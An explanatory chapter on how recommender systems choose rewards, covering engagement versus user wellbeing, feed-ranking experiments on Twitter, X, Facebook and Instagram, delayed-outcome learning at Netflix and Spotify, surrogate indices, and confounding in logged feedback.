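A viewer's satisfaction, her later judgement of what she watched and her wellbeing can diverge. A documentary about a famine may leave her miserable that night but glad the following week that she saw it. She may also fully approve of watching an hour of comedy every night, even though it is making her chronically tired. Services observe engagement constantly, satisfaction occasionally, and later judgement and wellbeing hardly ever. An engagement reward therefore depends on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want.

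### Two sets of preferences in one user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a bowl of potato chips to illustrate the weakness of assuming that engagement shows what users want. A guest who empties the bowl may want more, or may hope the host will put it out of reach, but a host who looks only at consumption will refill it in either case.

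Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. The researchers treat System 2's preferences as what the user really wants. They also assume the platform wants to make users happy but can observe only their behaviour, so the problem in the model doesn't come from greed.

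A visit to the app goes like this:

1. While Maya's System 2 is still interested, each video is worth $\bar{v}$ to her on average. Watching it costs her $W$, the value of whatever else she would have done with the time.
2. After each video, there is a probability $q$ that System 2 wants another. On average it wants $1/(1-q)$ videos.
3. Once System 2 has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her but still cost $W$ each. She leaves as soon as a video fails to tempt System 1. Each video tempts it with probability $p$, which the researchers call moreishness, so she watches $p/(1-p)$ extra videos on average.

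Her expected benefit $S$ and the expected number of videos $T$ are then

$$E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the benefit would be negative, System 2 doesn't open the app, and both are zero.

Suppose $W$ is 1, a video is worth 1.5 and $q$ is 0.9. Maya wants ten videos, and each gives her a net gain of half a unit. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

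| Moreishness ($p$) | Videos per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

An A/B test of the first version against the third would show a 40% rise in viewing, even though Maya lost 80% of the benefit. Her return visits wouldn't show this loss either, because in this model she comes back as long as a visit is worth anything to her. The platform would see engagement climb to 15 videos per visit and then drop to nothing, like a heavy user who suddenly deletes her account.

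But moreishness can benefit Maya if the changes that make videos more tempting also make them better. Suppose $\bar{v}$ is $1.5 + p$. Her benefit then rises from 5 to a peak of about 9.7, at roughly 12 videos per visit, before falling to zero at about 24. An engagement reward serves her well up to the peak, but the platform can't tell from her viewing time when it has passed it.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content that maximises engagement can be worse for users than the best available content in only two ways. It may be more "moreish" (harder to stop consuming), or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a string of instructional videos where one short video would do. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement is close to the best policy for users.

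They also suggest two ways for a platform to find out which situation it is in. The first is to survey people after visits of different lengths. If reported benefit rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down. The second is to ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. The difference measures regretted use, but driving it to zero would be a mistake. Regretted use is also zero among people who never open the app, and even at the peak in the last example, Maya watches about two videos more than she wanted.

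The model is theoretical, and the researchers didn't estimate $p$ or $q$ for any real service. It also leaves out habit by assuming that a visit today doesn't change what Maya will want tomorrow. Its main contribution is to show that longer use can accompany either more or less benefit, so other evidence is needed to tell whether users benefit.

### What people say about ranked posts

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested Twitter's engagement ranking in February 2023. They recruited 806 US users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

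The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores vary. Researchers often call 0.2 SD a small effect.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
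| Wanting to see such tweets: all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets: political tweets only | −0.18 |

The engagement ranking made people angrier and also slightly happier. Overall, they liked the tweets it chose a little better than the newest tweets, but they liked its political choices less. These results contradict the simple claim that engagement ranking gives people things they don't want. The idea that people have two sets of preferences fits the results for politics better than the results for everything else.

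The team then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by pooling each person's twenty or so tweets and keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced the problem.

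The simulation gave ranking by stated preferences an advantage by using people's actual answers, which a live ranker would have to predict. But it also put that ranking at a disadvantage, because Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of the twenty tweets, which may have left few civil posts from the other side to choose.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) compares X's feed with the general values of 715 US users instead of their reactions to single posts. The researchers scored posts on 19 basic values, ranging from humility to hedonism, according to Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You*. X's ranking was more likely to boost posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. According to a first-person account in Fast Company Middle East, the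 ranking also favoured posts about tradition, rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring for others or protecting nature.

According to Stanford, the team measured users' values with a survey, but the first-person account describes values that users had expressed in their own posts. The difference matters because posting is itself a kind of engagement. Content that clashes with users' values doesn't necessarily harm them, since people can have good reasons to read views they reject. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that X had since cut recommendations of rage-provoking content by a factor of ten, as reported in 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026).

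### Experiments lasting weeks or months

Ratings of posts can't show whether a feed affects people's lives. For that, researchers have to change the feed and wait.

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Guess and colleagues reported the results in 2023 in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* The study had more than 20,000 participants on each platform. People spent much less time in the apps, and the mix of political content they saw changed substantially, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or other political attitudes. The main outcomes were political, so the study provides little evidence about whether people felt better.

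Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) asked about wellbeing in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned X users in the United States to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD. Switching the other way lowered it by 0.06 SD, which could be due to chance. Neither switch had a significant effect on subjective wellbeing.

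The political results suggest caution about that null finding. Turning the ranking on made people's views on policy and current events 0.12 SD more conservative, but turning it off didn't make them less conservative. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. If ranking affects wellbeing as lastingly, an experiment that switches it off for seven weeks could miss the effect. Three quarters of the participants had started on the ranked feed, so the test of switching it on had far fewer people.

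The longest of these experiments, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to test alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. One group kept the normal ranking, and the others each got one of five new rankers. One ranker moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insulting or outraged ones down, while another added news from politically varied sources.

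On average, the new rankers reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 SD. Time in the app fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The increase on X is surprising if X's own ranking is good at maximising time. It suggests that a platform may be able to change its feed for social reasons without reducing use.

However, the new feeds worsened people's reported experiences on the platforms by 0.038 SD, on an index of whether they had made meaningful connections, learned something useful or had bad experiences in the previous two weeks. Most of the decline came from the ranker that added news and one that inserted posts challenging political stereotypes. Both added material from accounts people didn't follow.

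Wellbeing didn't detectably change. The researchers measured it with the WHO-5, a standard five-question survey that covers, for example, feeling cheerful and waking up rested. Because the study could detect a change of 0.027 SD in partisan hostility, it would probably have detected a much larger average effect on wellbeing. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw their usual feeds on their phones. Four of the rankers aimed to reduce polarization and one to improve knowledge of the news, but none aimed to make people feel better.

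Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media for a while were no less happy, and some appeared happier. These results cast doubt on using hours of use as a sign of benefit, but they don't show which posts to recommend to someone who keeps the app.

### Why the clock is the wrong competitor

Platforms have a reasonable answer to critics who want chronological feeds. In September 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told an Australian press briefing that when people turn off ranking, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and satisfaction scores drop sharply. Constantin (2026) reports in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* that Mosseri attributed this to companies, brands and publishers overwhelming a chronological feed.

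Constantin objects that the Australian proposal is meant to lower engagement, and that brands post so much because ranked feeds rewarded them for it. Both points are fair, but neither addresses satisfaction. If people like the app much less without ranking, that counts in favour of ranking, even for someone who doesn't care how much time people spend on it. How much it counts depends on what Instagram's scores measure. On Twitter, Milli and colleagues found that users preferred the ranked tweets only very slightly overall.

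Opinion polls don't establish whether engagement rewards serve users' wellbeing. In the United States, 46% of people prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest users, 38% prefer chronological feeds and 44% prefer algorithmic ones. Heavy users may know better what ranking does for them, or they may be the people who decide mostly on impulse (System 1).

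More importantly, a chronological feed has no reward, so it doesn't test a different one. Suppose that Maya follows an airline that posts forty times a day and an old friend who posts once a month. A chronological feed buries the friend's post among the airline's. A system that maximises engagement and one that maximises what Maya approves of on reflection would both move the friend's post to the top. They would rank a rant about a football referee differently, because she would reply to it and later wish she had ignored it. Comparing either system with a chronological feed mostly measures the benefit of finding the friend's post, which both systems provide.

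X's ranked feed in the Gauthier experiment reordered posts from accounts that people followed, hid some of those posts, and added posts from accounts they didn't follow. Any of these changes could explain a difference in outcomes.

A proper test would keep the candidate items, prediction models and page layout the same and change only the reward. The live tests of survey-based rewards at Google and Kuaishou came close, but they measured engagement and satisfaction with single items. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured broader outcomes, but most of its rankers changed which posts were available as well as their order. They also worked on batches of posts that the platforms' own algorithms had already selected.

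Even a perfect experiment on the feeds of a few thousand users would miss how ranking affects what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which kinds of post spread, and that this gradually changes what there is for anyone to see. During such an experiment, everyone else keeps writing for the old algorithm. A reward that looks weak in the experiment might do more good if the whole platform adopted it, or it might lead people to find new ways of gaming the system.

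### What a wellbeing reward would need

A service that wanted to reward wellbeing directly would first need a validated measure, one that researchers have checked against other evidence about how people are doing. The WHO-5 is a candidate, but scores on a general measure also change with bereavements, pay rises and the weather, which are likely to affect them far more than anything in a feed.

The service would also need enough answers. Of the 16,823 people who completed the first survey in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 3,739 completed the last one. Each week, the researchers also asked people one question in their feeds, about politics or how the platform made them feel. They found no significant effects in the answers to these questions, possibly because too few people replied. People who are doing badly may be especially hard to reach.

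The hardest requirement is to establish a causal link between individual recommendations and wellbeing. Suppose a new ranker raises wellbeing by 0.03 SD over six months, about the size of the effect on partisan hostility. An A/B test needs about 17,000 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that effect. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge saw about 21,000 items each on average. If every item contributed equally, detecting the effect of one item would take more than seven trillion people per group.

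Survey answers alone are not enough to learn a wellbeing reward for each item. A service could instead compare whole policies, or vary the share of one type of content, such as late-night autoplay clips, and measure wellbeing months later. It would then have to assume that each video of that type has the type's average effect. The service might also do better to change the app around the recommendations. In the Kleinberg model, reminders to take a break work like added items that are neither valuable nor moreish. They can make users better off when the content is hard to leave, but do little when it is easy to leave.

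Someone also has to decide what counts as users doing well, and at present that is mostly the company, which has a financial interest in the answer. Users could choose for themselves, but the people in the Milli study would have chosen feeds with fewer posts from their political opponents, which may be bad for everyone else. For the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a panel of academics picked three of the rankers and the research team picked two. The rankers slightly reduced hostility but made users' experiences slightly worse, and measurement can't determine whether that was a good trade. A modest approach would be to let each user set a goal, such as logging off by eleven, and reward the system for helping the user meet it. The reward would then track what users approve of on reflection, which is easier to ask about than wellbeing and leaves the judgement to the person it affects.

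### Rules on ranked feeds

Governments have mostly tried to let users opt out of ranking rather than specify what the ranking should maximise. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. In September 2026, Australia was consulting on a draft Digital Duty of Care bill that would go further by making platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. Prompting users could matter more than offering the option, since X already offered both ranked and unranked feeds in 2023, and 76% of the participants in the Gauthier study were using the ranked one, which was the default.

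The EU has also acted against design that encourages compulsive use. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act through its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. The Commission said that TikTok hadn't properly assessed how these features could harm users' wellbeing. It suggested remedies including screen-time breaks and changes to the recommender. Changing the recommender comes closer than offering an opt-out to changing the reward.

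## Learning when the outcome arrives weeks later

Suppose the developers of a podcast app have chosen a reward they trust, such as the number of days Maya listens to a show in the two months after she first tries it. For a show released on 1 March, the first complete counts arrive at the end of April. The app could wait for them and recommend new shows with almost no evidence until then. Or it could learn from a signal available the next day, such as whether she came back for a second episode, and risk promoting shows that people try twice and then drop.

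A bigger audience doesn't help, because the complete counts still take two months, and if next-day data favour the wrong shows, more of that data only increases the app's statistical confidence in them. Services avoid having to choose between complete counts and next-day data by treating early behaviour as evidence about the late outcome. They can weigh that evidence and correct it later.

### Netflix's predicted rewards

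Netflix would most like to know whether its recommendations lead members to keep their subscriptions. But Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, explain that the company finds retention impractical to optimise by itself. Instead, it trains a contextual bandit on a proxy reward, which depends on whether a member plays a recommended title, finishes it or gives it a thumbs-up. The simplest proxy is 1 for a play and 0 for anything else, but optimising too hard for plays ends up promoting clickbait.

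Netflix calls its search for a better proxy "reward engineering". The search runs in a cycle:

1. Someone forms a hypothesis about what satisfied members do, for instance that they finish a series and don't just start it.
2. The team writes a new proxy reward that gives credit for this behaviour.
3. It trains a new bandit policy on that reward.
4. An A/B test compares the new policy with the current one on measures of long-term satisfaction.

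A Netflix member may watch a few minutes of a series on the first day and take weeks to finish it, and some who finish never rate it thumbs up or down. If Netflix waited weeks for this feedback before training its policy, the policy would become outdated and do especially badly with new titles. Netflix therefore uses a separate model to predict the missing feedback from what the member has done so far, much as Google's network predicted missing survey answers.

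In a hypothetical system, a recommendation's reward is 1 point if the user plays the series, plus 3 if they finish it and 2 if they give it a thumbs-up. Maya has watched two of eight episodes, and the model estimates a 60% chance that she will finish and a 20% chance that she will leave a thumbs-up. The expected reward is 1 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 2, or 3.2 points. A week later she is on episode six, the estimates are 90% and 30%, and the expected reward for the same recommendation is 4.3. If she then gives up without leaving a thumbs-up, the reward falls to 1.

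Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward still depends entirely on observed behaviour, because the predictions come from it. They prefer this approach because a reward for finishing a title is easier to reason about than a complicated formula for early viewing. But the prediction model learns from past titles, so a slow-starting drama that most viewers end up loving would probably look weak until people finished it.

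A model with better inputs or a better architecture sometimes predicts logged behaviour more accurately but shows no gain, or even a loss, in an A/B test. Pan and colleagues regard the improvement to the model as real and usually attribute the poor test result to the reward. If the reward overvalues plays, for example, a better model will recommend more titles that people start and then abandon. They adjust the reward to suit the improved model and test again.

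That explanation is plausible, but it makes it easy to keep adjusting the reward until a test comes out well. If ten versions of the reward are all useless and each has a 2.5% chance of a false positive, there is a 22% chance that at least one will seem to work. Testing the winning version again would catch most of these false positives.

### A belief that changes as listeners return

Spotify's method also tracks the uncertainty of its predictions. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) uses a Bayesian filter, which represents its estimate for each show as a mean and a variance and updates both as evidence comes in.

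Imagine a newly released show. Similar shows in the past averaged 5 listening days per new listener, with a variance of 4, so the filter starts from there. After ten days, the behaviour of the first listeners points to 9 days, and the variance of the error in that estimate is also 4. The filter weights each number by the inverse of its variance:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{5/4 + 9/4}{1/4 + 1/4} = 7, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{1/4 + 1/4} = 2.$$

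The new mean is halfway between the two numbers because they are equally reliable. If the early estimate had an error variance of 12, the mean would move only to 6. With an error variance of 1, it would move to 8.2.

To get an estimate for two months out of ten days, the filter relies on older shows with complete records. Each listener's record is a row of 59 zeros and ones, one for each day after she discovered the show. From these rows the filter learns the average pattern $\mu$, how the days vary together from show to show ($\Sigma$), and how they vary among listeners to the same show ($V$). When a listener to a new show has been around for $\ell$ days, the filter compares what she did, $z_{\ell}$, with what it expected, and updates its belief about all 59 days:

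$$\mu' = \mu + \Sigma_{\cdot\ell}\,(\Sigma_{\ell\ell} + V_{\ell\ell})^{-1}(z_{\ell} - \mu_{\ell}).$$

The term $\Sigma_{\cdot\ell}$ links the days already observed to future days. If shows with a busy first week usually have a busy sixth week, a busy first week raises the forecast for the sixth.

An early estimate can be wrong because few people have tried the show, or because listening in the first days doesn't fully predict later listening. More listeners reduce only the first source of error. In Spotify's data, even with an unlimited number of listeners, the first eight days would explain only half of the variance in long-run listening between shows, while the first month would explain 95%.

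The method chooses recommendations by Thompson sampling, which draws a random number from the current probability distribution for each show and recommends the show with the highest draw. A second, untried show still has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, so it would beat the first show in about one draw in five. The app therefore still recommends it occasionally, and stops recommending the weaker shows as evidence accumulates.

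### Testing the filter on podcasts

McDonald and colleagues simulated the method with 8.77 million listening records from Spotify. They learned the starting beliefs from 200 shows released in late 2021 and treated 200 shows from early 2022 as the new releases. The average number of listening days after discovery varied a lot between shows, with a quarter of them below 2.6 and another quarter above 4.6.

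The researchers compared four learners over 180 simulated days. One used the filter, one used no data from a listener until her record was complete, and one used only whether she returned the next day. The fourth, an "oracle", received each complete record immediately, which is impossible in practice but shows the best achievable performance. The learner with the filter did nearly as well as the oracle. The one that waited for complete records did badly for 60 days. The next-day learner did as well as the filter for about a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on shows that weren't the best over two months.

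A longer paper, also called *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), added a test that replaced the oldest show in a catalogue of 60 each day. The filter's total shortfall was less than half that of either the next-day learner or the learner that waited. The test put the learner that waited at a disadvantage, because each new show left the catalogue just as its first complete records came in.

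When the filter started with uninformative beliefs that contained no links between days, it did about as badly as the learner that waited. Most of its advantage therefore comes from information about older shows, and would shrink if new releases behaved differently. The theory also assumes that people who get the recommendation at different times respond alike. This might not hold for a famous host's show if devoted fans find it in the first week and casual listeners arrive later.

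The same paper proves a limit on regret, the average gap between the listening days that the best show would have earned and those that the recommended shows did earn. Apart from a small rounding term,

$$E[\text{regret on day } t] \;\le\; e^{-\text{VoPF}(t)} \; \sigma_R \sqrt{\frac{2N \ln N}{\sigma_R^2/\sigma_0^2 + n_t}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of shows, $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the starting belief, $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance among listeners to one show, and $n_t$ is the number of recommendations old enough to have complete records. VoPF, the value of progressive feedback, measures how much information about a show's true average the incomplete records could add to the complete ones. For normal distributions, it is half the logarithm of the ratio of the variance without the early feedback to the variance with it.

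In the invented example, early feedback cut the variance from 4 to 2, which gives a value of 0.35 and lowers the limit on regret by 29%. Feedback that removed 95% of the variance would lower the limit by 78%, and useless feedback would leave it unchanged. The limit is very loose. With 200 shows, a starting variance of 4 and no complete records, the limit before the reduction is 92 listening days, although a listener can't have more than 59 listening days. The reduction factor is more useful, and in simulations the filter's actual advantage followed it closely.

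Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test on a shelf of podcasts that were new to each user. Both versions ranked shows by the chance that the user would try the show, multiplied by the expected number of days they would then listen to it. The control version estimated listening days with the earlier model from Maystre and colleagues, which relied on complete 60-day records, while the new version used the filter.

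| Change per recommendation seen | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| First listens | nearly +30% | slightly down |
| Days of listening over 60 days | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | over +50% | over +10% |

The number of recommendations people saw hardly changed, so the improvement came from choosing different shows. Looking back six months later, Zhang and colleagues found that, among recent releases, the filter had shifted recommendations away from the half that were worst at retaining listeners.

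These are very large effects for an A/B test, but the control was weak for new releases. It gave every show without complete records the same default number of listening days, so for those shows the test compared using early evidence with using none. The live version also ranked shows by the mean of its belief and did no deliberate exploration, so the result supports the filter but provides no evidence about Thompson sampling. The table includes only listening that followed directly from a recommendation on the shelf, and some of that may have replaced listening to other shows.

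### Surrogate indices and what they assume

Companies face the same delay when they decide whether to launch a new ranker after a two-week A/B test. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate the ranker's long-run effect. A surrogate is an early proxy that researchers choose because it predicts a later outcome, and a surrogate index combines several surrogates into one prediction of that outcome.

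The method needs two data sets. The experiment records which version each user got and what she did in the first two weeks. A set of older records contains the same early behaviour together with the late outcome. Analysts use the older records to estimate the index, which is the average late outcome $Y$ among people with given early signals $S$ and background $X$:

$$\text{index}(s, x) = E[\,Y \mid S = s,\; X = x\,].$$

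They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-run effect is the difference between the two groups' average index. Suppose that in the older records, each extra active day in the first fortnight goes with 3 more active days over the next five months, and each extra topic watched goes with 0.5 more. If the new ranker adds 0.1 active days and 0.2 topics per user, its estimated effect is 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.4 active days per user.

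The central assumption is that the new ranker affects the late outcome only through the early signals. Once we know a user's early signals and background, also knowing which ranker she had must not help us predict that outcome. The older records must also be comparable, meaning that the same early behaviour leads to the same average outcome in both data sets.

Athey and colleagues use clickbait to show how this can fail. People who click on an informative advert want the product, and many of them buy it, while people who click on a clickbait advert don't want it. An index based only on clicks and learned from informative adverts would wrongly predict that the clickbait leads to purchases.

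The same thing could happen with podcasts. Suppose that with honest titles, 10 of every 100 people start a show and 4 are still listening two months later, so the index counts each start as 0.4 of a lasting listener. If 20 people start with a misleading title but only the same 4 stay, the index predicts 8 lasting listeners, a gain of 4, when the true gain is zero. A second signal, such as whether people finish the first episode, would probably expose most of the error, which is one reason to combine several signals.

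An index can be wrong even if nobody misleads users. People with a lot of free time watch more this week and also more in five months. The older records therefore exaggerate how much getting people to watch more this week increases their later viewing. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change could raise early engagement while lowering retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. The company can't detect either problem from its two data sets, because neither contains both the ranker a user had and her late outcome.

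Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training experiment in California. An index based on the first six quarters came close to the measured effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting the full nine years. But a training course ends, whereas a company keeps using a ranker after launching it. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) point out that a permanent change keeps affecting people after the early signals are measured, so it violates the method's central assumption by definition. Their paper reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

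### Behaviour that predicts visits five months later

Someone still has to find good surrogates. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, looked for them in the logs of a very large, unnamed platform. They followed 2 million people who started out as infrequent visitors. Only about 2.3% had become frequent visitors five months later, which makes the change far too rare and slow to serve as a reward for single recommendations. The researchers therefore measured five patterns of behaviour over two-week periods:

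- diversity, or how widely a user's choices spread across topics
- repeated consumption, the share of items that she had already consumed before
- high-quality consumption, the share of items that she spent a long time on or mostly finished
- persistent topics, the share of her topics that she kept going back to
- page revisits, or how soon she returned to the home page, the search page or an item's page and found something that held her attention

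People who became frequent visitors explored more topics but also concentrated more on their favourites. Their share of high-quality consumption rose from under 20% to 46%, and their share of persistent topics from 15% to 47%.

A model that used these patterns from the first four weeks could partly predict who would become a frequent visitor. Given one person who did and one who didn't, it ranked the future frequent visitor higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among people who had consumed similar numbers of items at the start, accuracy fell to between 57% and 63%, so part of the original accuracy probably came from how active people already were.

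Diversity and the time between home page visits were the most consistent predictors, so Wang and colleagues built each into the reward of a REINFORCE recommender. For diversity, they used the entropy $D = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the user's recent consumption that falls in topic $i$. They multiplied the original reward by

$$\exp\left[\,5\,(D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}})\,\right].$$

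If Maya has watched nine football videos in the past fortnight and then watches one about gardening, her entropy rises from 0 to 0.33 and the gardening video earns about five times its usual reward. After 99 football videos, it would earn only 1.3 times its usual reward. The home page version multiplied the reward by 11 if the user consumed the item and then returned to the home page within a set time for another high-quality item.

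In live A/B tests, both rewards made people visit more often. The effect of the diversity reward grew during the experiment, and most of the gain from the home page reward came from infrequent visitors. These tests are much better evidence than the predictions from logs. But the researchers didn't test the other three patterns as rewards, and they judged the diversity reward by a proxy for long-term visits. Returning to the home page soon is nearly the same as visiting often, so rewarding it was likely to raise visits.

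### How often early results mislead

Netflix has tested how well two weeks of data predict results at two months. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied 1,098 versions of its personalisation algorithms, predicting a member's average daily outcome over 63 days from the same outcome in the first 14 days. The predictions and the 63-day measurements agreed about 95% of the time on whether a version had a significant effect.

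This figure slightly overstates how well the method works. About four in five of the 63-day results weren't significant, so a rule that never found an effect would have agreed that often. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average they are used to predict. The results for launches are more informative. Of the versions that the two-week prediction would have launched, 79% would also have passed at two months, and none had done significant harm. But the prediction would have missed 35% of the versions that passed at two months. The Netflix researchers consider this acceptable because short tests allow up to four times as many experiments, and they would need only about 53% more experiments to make up for the misses.

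The experts at the Sigerson workshop mostly agreed that early and late effects have the same sign. They also thought that the early version of the outcome itself is often hard to beat as a surrogate. The exceptions they named include changes to signals of content quality, which matter a great deal for media recommendation. Sigerson and colleagues cite several:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
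|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality terms, including one for clickbait, from some users' ranking | Higher activity by most measures after a month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time in the app | More time in the app after a year |

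Such reversals may be rare, but it's hard to be sure. If YouTube had ended its test after three weeks, it would have recorded a failure and missed the recovery. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic evidence is scarce, because long experiments are expensive and companies choose which ones to continue.

Where a company has enough past experiments, the workshop's experts prefer to learn surrogates from them instead of from ordinary user records. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past A/B tests to justify a new proxy metric, which it has since calculated for 257 tests. Comparing early and late effects across experiments can also mislead. If one group happens to contain keener viewers, its early and late results will both look good, so the two will appear related even across experiments that changed nothing. One solution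 is to split each experiment's users in half and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

Training a policy on a surrogate is riskier than using a surrogate to judge a finished product. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), which compares methods for targeting customers, offers some encouraging evidence that it can work. Policies trained directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing approach. A policy trained on a surrogate index did about as well as one trained on actual revenue over 18 months, although Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison had little statistical power.

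One workshop participant described how a surrogate can fail once people optimise it. Past experiments might show that engagement on day 7 correlates with engagement on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise day-7 engagement without improving day-60 engagement. A reinforcement learner could find a similar strategy without anyone intending it. The only way to detect this is to run some experiments long enough to measure the long-term outcome, and at least seven platforms now test single features for three months or more.

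## Why logged feedback misleads about cause and effect

Even a complete record of what Maya did over two months isn't enough for a podcast app to measure how much its recommendation affected her behavior. That would also require a record of the same two months with a different recommendation, which doesn't exist.

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. Let $Y(a)$ be what a user would do on a given occasion if the service showed her $a$. On Tuesday evening, Maya has one potential outcome for a drama, $Y(\text{drama})$, and another for a quiz show, $Y(\text{quiz})$. The effect of showing her the drama instead of the quiz is the difference between them. If the service shows her the drama, the log records $Y(\text{drama})$, and nobody will observe $Y(\text{quiz})$ for that evening. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, compare this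 to medicine, where a doctor sees how a patient does on the drug she took but not how she would have done on another.

Averaging over many users can sometimes make up for the responses missing from the log. The goal is to estimate $E[Y(a)]$, the average response if the service showed $a$ to everyone. The log gives $E[Y \mid A = a]$, the average response among users who were shown $a$. The two are equal if the choice of what to show is independent of how users would respond, but a recommender is designed to base that choice on how users are likely to respond.

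### An effect that isn't there

Suppose an app shows mostly quizzes in the morning and mostly dramas in the evening. People have more time in the evening, so they finish more of whatever they start, and genre has no effect on whether they finish.

| | Dramas shown | Dramas finished | Quizzes shown | Quizzes finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Evening | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
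| Whole day | 100 | 52 (52%) | 100 | 28 (28%) |

Over the whole day, dramas seem almost twice as successful as quizzes. The confounder here is the time of day. To correct for it, we compare the genres at each time of day and then average over the times:

$$E[Y(a)] = \sum_x P(x)\, E[\,Y \mid A = a,\; X = x\,].$$

Half of the recommendations are in the morning, so both genres get $0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 60\%$, or 40%. This works only if the log includes the time of day and the app has shown both genres at both times. If it had never shown a drama in the morning, the formula would need a morning rate for dramas that couldn't be calculated from the log.

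Confounding can also reverse a real difference. Suppose people finish 25% of quizzes in the morning and 65% in the evening, so that quizzes do better than dramas at both times. Over the whole day, dramas still lead by 52% to 33%. This is Simpson's paradox. An app that relied on the daily totals would replace quizzes with dramas, and people would finish fewer shows.

### Selection of what people see and rate

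Both the system and its users affect which responses a real log contains. The system shows items it predicts people will like, and people mostly watch and rate what they expect to like. Horror fans rate horror films but rarely romances, so the log contains few of the low ratings that would reveal a bad prediction.

Schnabel and colleagues tested how misleading this can be. They filled in a complete table of film ratings, then revealed about 5% of it, with high ratings far more likely to appear than low ones. One deliberately bad predictor turned some one-star ratings into fives, and another turned the same number of four-star ratings into fives. The first was worse, with a true average error of 0.102 stars compared with 0.026 for the second. But on the revealed ratings alone, the first appeared to have an error of 0.011 and the second 0.173, so the worse predictor looked much better.

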